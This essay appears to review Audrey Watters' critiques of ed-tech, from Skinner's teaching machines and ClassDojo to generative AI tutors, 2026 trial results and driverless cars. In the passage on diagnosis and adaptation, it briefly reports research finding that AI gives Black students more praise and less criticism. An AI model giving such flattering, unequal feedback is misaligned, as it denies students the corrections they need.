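The software Watters attacked in 2015 is a poor fit as a descendant of Skinner's teaching machine. It relied on multiple-choice questions, which Skinner rejected, as Watters herself noted in June 2018. It also chose questions using item response theory, which favors those a student has an even chance of getting right, while Skinner wanted frames that almost nobody gets wrong. A question that a student has a 95% chance of getting right provides less than a fifth as much information as one with even odds, so a program built to measure what students know would avoid most of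 the frames Skinner wrote.

Intelligent tutoring systems are an even worse fit. Their designers look for the misconception behind an error, while Skinner distrusted explanations that appealed to the mind and tried to prevent errors altogether. Their step-by-step feedback does look like Skinner's small steps and instant confirmation.

The influence of animal research is clearer in reinforcement learning, a branch of AI that trains a program by rewarding actions that turn out well. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who did much to develop it, credit psychologists' work on animal learning. Nobody can tell from such origins whether a given program or spelling app is good for the people who use it.

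### ClassDojo: conditioning with a scoreboard

Some current products do work by reward, whether or not they descend from Skinner's teaching machine. Watters' best example is ClassDojo, an app for managing classroom behavior. In both 2018 and 2020, she said that operant conditioning was at its core.

In the points system that made the app popular, a teacher decides which behaviors count, such as helping others or staying on task. When a child does one of these things, the teacher taps the child's name on a phone or computer to add a point. The teacher can also take points off, for example for talking out of turn. Each child has a cartoon monster and a running score, which the teacher can show to the whole class on a screen. Parents can follow their own child's points at home.

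This is close to what Skinner had in mind. The reward comes at once, and a teacher can give it without stopping the lesson. He wrote that reinforcement in the classroom could take over the function of "discipline". But he would probably have disliked the lost points, because a child who loses one in front of the class is again working under threat, which he wanted to get rid of.

By the behaviorists' own definition, the points reinforce a behavior only if children then do it more often. The scores can't show whether this happens, because a class total may rise when children behave better or when the teacher gets more generous. A fair test would have an observer count interruptions for a few weeks without points, a few weeks with them and a few weeks without them again. If interruptions fell when the points were introduced and rose when they were removed, the points probably caused the change.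 The test would not measure whether the children had learned more.

ClassDojo also doesn't represent the rest of ed-tech well, because it rewards conduct, while tutoring software mostly responds to answers. When a program shows a student that 7 × 8 is 56, not 54, the student gets information as well as a small reward or disappointment. Skinner noted that his own machine also showed students the right answer whenever it marked them wrong. A student who learns from a correction is not simply repeating what earned a reward, so Watters' July 2020 claim that "Ed-tech is operant conditioning" goes too far.

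### Does it amount to social control?

She wrote that sentence in a talk on Hack Education about her new dog, Poppy, a Rottweiler mix. She was teaching Poppy to sit at street corners by rewarding her when she did. Watters noted the irony of using Skinner's method when she had just finished a book against his influence.

If the method is fine for Poppy, the problem with using it in schools must be something other than the rewards. Watters argued in the same talk that conditioning relies on deprivation, so behaviorist ed-tech "relies on suffering". This may be true for a hungry pigeon, but it's a stretch for a child at a spelling machine, whose reward was being right and moving on. In a passage reproduced in New Learning Online's *Skinner's Behaviourism*, Skinner wrote that finding new rewards mattered less than making better use of those already available.

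Her better answer concerns freedom. Unlike a dog, which only has to obey, a child will grow up to decide what is worth doing. In EdSurge's *The Long and Surprising History of 'Teaching Machines'* (2021), she said there was "very, very little freedom in Skinner's vision". His students could set their own pace, but somebody else had already chosen every step. That describes the machine well, but it also describes many textbooks, so it is a better argument against a whole school day of programmed lessons than against fifteen minutes of spelling.

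The most detailed hostile review, *The Quest for an "Automatic Teacher"*, came from Michael Horn, a co-founder of the Clayton Christensen Institute, which promotes innovation in education. Horn called the book's history "solid" and its storytelling compelling but disputed nearly all of Watters' conclusions. He objected to the subtitle, *The History of Personalized Learning*, because tutoring and Montessori schools belong in that history too. He is right, and Watters had said in October 2018 that personalized learning was arguably thousands of years old. Dockterman (2018), in *Insights from 200+ years of personalized learning*, also treats personalized learning as a long struggle to fit mass schooling to individual children.

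Horn also accused her of inconsistency, because she says that behaviorist methods work badly yet credits them with Google's success. This is a weak objection to her view of teaching, because getting someone to click on an advertisement is much easier than getting them to understand fractions, and Horn himself doubted that such methods carry over to schools. But it does raise a problem for the claim about social control, since less effective software is less able to control anyone. Kelkar similarly worried that critics such as Zuboff, who describe these systems as irresistible, end up advertising them. Watters could reply that a program that fails to teach may still take up hours in which a student might have done something freer. That complaint is reasonable, but much less serious than a charge of social engineering.

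Horn's last objection was that Watters's historical examples fall well short of showing that today's products will reduce anyone's freedom. In *Reviews and Talks*, Watters (2021) replied only that he had policed her tone and that his dislike of the book was no surprise. Horn has the stronger argument here. Skinner wanted to redesign society, and his novel *Walden Two* describes a community run on his principles, but his ambitions are not evidence of what a points app does to a nine-year-old. To find that out, someone would have to follow children who had spent years earning points and see whether they behaved differently, or chose less for themselves, once the points stopped.

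In one respect ClassDojo is more worrying than Skinner's machine was, because a low score counts against the child, and the child's parents can see it that evening. Skinner, by contrast, collected his students' paper strips to find the frames that too many of them got wrong, and then rewrote those frames. He called the student the "final authority" on whether a program was any good.

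## Watters on generative AI, and how the earlier claims have fared

Watters took a break from ed-tech after her book came out. In the podcast interview *Audrey Watters' 'Second Breakfast'*, Selwyn introduced Watters' newsletter as a turn to fitness technology, food and exercise. By 2025 she was writing about schools again, and mostly about generative AI, which refers to models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that produce text, images or code in reply to a prompt.

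In *I'm Sorry. There's Been a Misunderstanding*, a keynote for the university consortium AMICAL in May, Watters (2025) used the same passage from Papert, paper by Bloom and prediction by Suppes as she had in October 2015. She also showed a slide listing the AI that people overlook when they discuss AI in education, including facial recognition in exam software, algorithms for hiring teachers and predictions of which students will stay enrolled.

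A year later, in *Broken Record* (Second Breakfast, 1 May 2026), Watters wrote that she repeats herself because the industry keeps repackaging the same ideas. "Intelligent tutoring systems" became "adaptive learning", then "personalized learning", and now AI tutors.

That is fair as a history of the sales pitch, but the engineering changed a great deal. The older programs depended on questions or steps written in advance. A language model builds its reply piece by piece from the whole conversation so far, so it can discuss even VanLehn's hard case, why the blues are popular, for as long as the student likes. But nobody has checked the reply before the student reads it.

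### ELIZA and the argument about care

Her August 2015 talk in Madison comes closest to what she now writes about chatbots. Its main example was ELIZA, a program written in the mid-1960s by the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. ELIZA scanned what a person typed for keywords and answered with stock phrases in the manner of a sympathetic therapist. If someone typed that their father had died, it asked them to say more about their family, but it eventually asked about family whatever anyone typed. Weizenbaum's students confided in the program even though they knew it did not care about them. According to one story, a secretary was furious to learn that Weizenbaum could read her conversations.

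In the text on Hack Education, Watters called this "a performance of care". She connected it to Alan Turing's imitation game, which began as a parlor game where a man answers written questions while pretending to be a woman. Turing gave the man's part to a machine. The gender mattered to Watters because people expect women, and teachers, to do the listening and comforting, and seldom value that work. She argued that even grading is exhausting because it is emotional as well as intellectual work. If a machine takes over these tasks, students get only a performance of care, which also hides the collection of their data. She feared that students would not mind, because they did not expect their teachers to care either.

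Watters made the argument again about generative AI in *AI Grief Observed*, a talk at Illinois State University, where she called AI "the antithesis of education". She spoke of the death of her son in May 2020, a few weeks before OpenAI released GPT-3, and of the grief she hears from teachers and students over what AI threatens to do to education. She said that people grieve because they care, and that they know the machines don't care.

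The ELIZA story supports Watters less than it seems to. If people opened up to a program that matched keywords, simulated care may be enough for some of a tutor's work, such as getting a shy student to admit to being lost. Whether the encouragement is sincere may also make no difference to how well the student learns algebra.

Care matters more when the student isn't talking to the tutor. A teacher who cares about a student notices when the homework stops and tries to find out why, whereas a chatbot mostly does nothing until the student sends a message. If this version of the argument is right, students left alone with a chatbot tutor will often not use it.

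### The robot tutor's list of tasks

In the October 2015 keynote on Hack Education, Watters set out what a robot tutor would have to do to match a good human one. It would need to know the subject, work out which misconception lay behind a wrong answer, follow the student's working and give feedback along the way. It would also have to understand and answer the student's questions, and have a model of good teaching and some idea of how students differ, so that it could adapt. She called these "incredibly knotty problems" and concluded that robot tutors "can't yet get beyond their script".

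That was a reasonable description in 2015, and she qualified it with "yet". It doesn't describe current models, which don't follow a script.

Knowing the subject is the easiest task to check. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reported that models had reached 94% by September on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Such a model can easily do school algebra and follow a page of it line by line.

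Generative AI systems can also handle free conversation. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Nobody could do that with ELIZA's stock phrases. Persuading is different from teaching, though, and a tutor this persuasive could also be very convincing when it was wrong.

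It is less certain that AI can diagnose students' mistakes or adapt to different students. A model can suggest a likely reason for a wrong answer, but someone who is good at math may still be bad at seeing why a twelve-year-old adds the denominators of two fractions. In May 2026, Second Breakfast linked to a report by the journalist Jill Barshay on research that found AI gives Black students more praise and less criticism. This is a kind of adaptation, but it gives those students less information about what to correct.

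In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on 23 November, Watters (2026) asked whether AI now works as advertised and answered, "Um no. It is not." She also accused people who fear superintelligence of vastly exaggerating what AI can do. Her assessment of the models is out of date, and she said in the same talk that she mostly doesn't keep up because she is trying to stay offline.

Her criticism of the products that schools buy has held up better. *Study*, a September 2026 EdSurge article by Apfel, reports that the nonprofit EdReports looked at ten vendors that had put AI into their teaching materials, and only one had third-party evidence that the AI features improved results. Watters made the same complaint about Knewton eleven years earlier. Second Breakfast's *The Broken Record*, from early 2026, discusses an investigation of Alpha School, a private school that advertises two hours of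 academic work a day and an AI curriculum. Emanuel Maiberg of 404 Media found that the school used language models to write reading assignments and exercises, and that some of the results were garbled. Even a model that can do hard mathematics can produce such errors, and a school that doesn't read the output before publishing it won't catch them.

### Do students learn more?

Three randomized trials from 2026 address this more directly than any benchmark, and their results point in different directions.

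The best result comes from *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (Google DeepMind, 2026), which tested eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with Google's Gemini tutor. Math scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Google put this at more than a year of typical progress. That is impressive for eight weeks, but it also means that students there typically gain less than 0.26 standard deviations in a year. The effect is about a third of VanLehn's average for step-based tutors, although such figures depend heavily on how closely the test matches the lessons. The strongest students gained most, so the tutor may widen the gap between them and their classmates while raising the average.

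In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, a free library of lessons and exercises, with an added AI tutor. The gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. Students seldom used the tutor.

The low use makes the result hard to interpret. Suppose one student in ten uses a tutor regularly and gains 0.3 standard deviations, while the others gain nothing. The average then rises by only 0.03, which a trial in 18 schools could easily fail to detect. So the tutor might work well for the few students who use it regularly, even though a school that buys it for everyone would see an average gain of only 0.03.

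In the third trial, access to a tutor lowered students' grades. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu et al., 2026) followed 30 instructors at an American university. Sections with access to the tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than other sections of the same course, which would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Students may have let the tutor do work they would otherwise have learned from. If so, a tutor that answers any question at any hour could be worse for some students than one that makes them struggle, and the skill that Watters thought machines lacked in 2015 would be part of the problem.

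In *The Broken Record*, Watters quoted the math educator Dan Meyer, who predicted that AI tutors would fail because "it's humans who help humans do hard things". The trial results fit that prediction fairly well. The clear gain came where a teacher ran the sessions, and the Tennessee students mostly ignored the tutor, which is consistent with the argument about care. But the trials also differed in country, product, age group and measure of success, so they don't show that the teacher caused the difference. A better test would give the same tutor to two sets of classes, with teachers leading its use in one set and students using it on their own in the other.

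Watters went further than Meyer, writing that the odds of success were "non-existent" and that there would be no AI tutor revolution, just as there had been none for MOOCs, personalized learning, computer-assisted instruction or teaching machines. She wrote this before any of the three trials came out. "Non-existent" is too strong, because the Sierra Leone trial is already an ordinary success, but she may well be right that there will be no revolution.

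### Driverless cars and MOOCs

Watters' confidence comes largely from two earlier predictions, both involving Sebastian Thrun. He led Google's work on driverless cars and then founded Udacity, which sold massive open online courses (MOOCs). In October 2015 she compared the two projects because both relied on collecting huge amounts of data in the hope of better models.

In May 2026, Watters returned to the comparison in *Self-Driving School*. In the 2010s, the press expected millions of American drivers to lose their jobs soon. She wrote that about 8.5 million people still drive for a living, but gave no source for the figure. She blamed the technology more than the regulators, and wrote that AI "cannot and will not replace these workers anytime soon".

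She is right about the jobs, but the number of drivers is weak evidence about what the cars can do. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, 2026) reported in November that Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week. If a full-time driver gives 80 rides a week, that is the work of about 6,250 people, or less than 0.1% of 8.5 million. Even a perfect driverless car would barely affect the employment figures if it operated in only a few cities.

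The safety record is better evidence, and it mostly contradicts Watters's claim that drivers' skills "still far surpass the machinery". Waymo found that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Her claim is wrong for ordinary city trips, but it holds where traffic cones make the route confusing. In November California barred the cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

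The forecasters were partly right about what the technology would be able to do, but badly wrong about when. Someone who concluded in 2016 that driverless taxis were a fantasy would have been wrong within a decade, and someone who dismisses AI tutors because Knewton's engine was crude could turn out to be wrong too.

MOOCs are a better precedent for her case. Thrun said a 2011 TED talk about teaching by video, given by Khan Academy founder Salman Khan, inspired him to put a Stanford course on AI online for free. He later predicted that in fifty years the world would have only ten universities, and that Udacity would be one of them. Watters pointed out in 2013 that this would mean ending college sports. The fifty years aren't up until 2062, but tens of thousands of colleges are still open. The consulting firm Accenture has bought Udacity, once valued at over a billion dollars, for a rumored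 $80 million.

Unlike driverless cars, MOOCs had no major technical problem to solve. Anyone with an internet connection could watch the lectures, but universities survived because students go to college for a degree, for other people and sometimes for sports. An AI tutor that works perfectly could likewise fail to replace schools. That is a stronger reason for doubt than the software's limits, and better models won't remove it.

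### When it no longer matters whether it works

In 2015 Watters based much of her argument on the lack of evidence that the software taught anything. In her November 2026 talk, she said that AI remains a major societal problem whether or not it "works". She was replying to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who call AI a "normal technology", possibly as transformative as electricity but not a new species about to take over. Watters objected that "normal" makes the technology's course sound inevitable. She wants people to ask who has power over it.

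Her political criticism has widened accordingly, from austerity in 2015 to authoritarianism now. In June 2025 Second Breakfast's *War Pigs* opened with the arrest of a New York politician, a Supreme Court decision and Israel's strikes on Iran before it turned to AI and education. *To Dismantle Democracy, You Subvert Public Schools* (Watters, 2026) described ed-tech as part of a conservative effort, at least fifty years old, to dismantle public education. In a footnote, she moved the start of that effort back to white resistance to school integration in 1954. *Maintenance* (Watters, 2026), published on 2 December, relayed a suggestion that the tech industry's interest in email newsletters had been part of a plan for an authoritarian future.

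Some of this is easy to document, such as schools handing work to private companies. The larger claim is much harder to test, because almost anything a technology company does can count as support for it. It also doesn't help a teacher decide whether to use a particular program, since a company with alarming politics can still make good tutoring software. Watters might reply that this is why "does it work?" was never the only question. But then she needs another way to tell harmful products from useful ones, and judging them by who profits would condemn nearly all of them, including textbooks.

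The arrival of AI ed-tech in schools for the rich has weakened Watters' older explanation that the most vulnerable students get the robot because of austerity. In September 2026 she contrasted Rocketship, a chain of charter schools that mainly served low-income students of color, with Alpha School, which is expensive and exclusive. She quoted the sociologist Tressie McMillan Cottom, who wrote that AI ed-tech "is experimenting on the rich instead of the poor". Watters accepted that this may be a rupture, but she stressed the continuity. Many of the investors are indeed the same, but austerity can't explain Alpha School, where parents pay high fees for software and are not short of money for teachers.

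Chatbots also complicate her account of whose goals the software serves. *Who Is Ed-Tech For?* (Watters, July 2026) argues that ed-tech fails students partly because students and teachers are often not the ones who buy it. But students started using ChatGPT without a school buying it for them. Their own goals now matter more than the administrators', and their goal may be to finish an essay. The chatbot's maker wants them to come back, and both can get what they want without the students learning anything.

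Her strongest new example is Atomic, a tool built by Arizona State University. She wrote in the *Broken Record* newsletter that it took lectures, videos and other course materials without the professors' knowledge or consent. The university used the materials to train a chatbot that offers short personalized lessons for $5 a month. The education researcher Ben Williamson saw this as part of a push by universities to turn everything they have into a data asset.

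If her account is right, this is a clearer wrong than the one she saw in Turnitin, whose users had at least clicked "I agree". The professors made the material to teach their own students, and somebody else now sells it in pieces. Atomic drew on the learning management system, the software where professors post readings and collect assignments. Watters argued in her Princeton talk, *The Blackboard Way of Knowledge* (2026), that such systems laid the groundwork for AI. Atomic shows one way this can happen, since a university that keeps every course in one place can copy them all without asking anyone.

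It also fits her view of automation as a decision by employers. In *AI Grief Observed* she said that robots and AI were not coming for people's jobs, but that "management probably is." In *The Work Ahead*, Watters (2026) wrote that "Ed-Tech is Management", a newsletter she had sent out in early November, was about outsourcing and "managed services".

Watters recommends refusal, as she did in 2015, when she told the Madison audience that unplugging one by one would not be enough and that people had "to strike en masse". Refusal once came at the end of her talks but now appears in their titles. In *Present Company Excepted*, Watters (2026) called the phrase "here to stay" speculation and pointed to school districts that had already adopted moratoriums or bans. Her November talk was part of a series supported by a campus chapter of the California Faculty Association, whose organizers also promoted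 a petition to cancel California State University's ChatGPT Edu.

After the midterm elections that month, Watters said "I told you so", arguing that many voters hate AI. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But the bans show that schools can say no, though they have less power over what a student does at home.

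Her tone has also become harsher. In 2015 she mocked Knewton but reported VanLehn's numbers, even though they counted against her argument. In Second Breakfast's *The Prime Directive*, she wrote that ed-tech cannot get worse the way other platforms do, because it is "shitty from the get-go". The line is funny, but it doesn't help a principal choose between two programs.

She does not want a return to the past either. She wrote that blue books and oral exams were an unimaginative answer to AI, and that colleges should redesign themselves around human knowledge and flourishing. Downes, who had objected to her 2020 talk, was "more or less in agreement" but added that it was harder to say what this would mean in practice. Watters had the same difficulty with Papert's approach in 2015, when she had no trial to offer. The moratoriums could now provide something close to a trial, if someone compares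 what students learn in those districts with what they learn in similar districts that kept the software.
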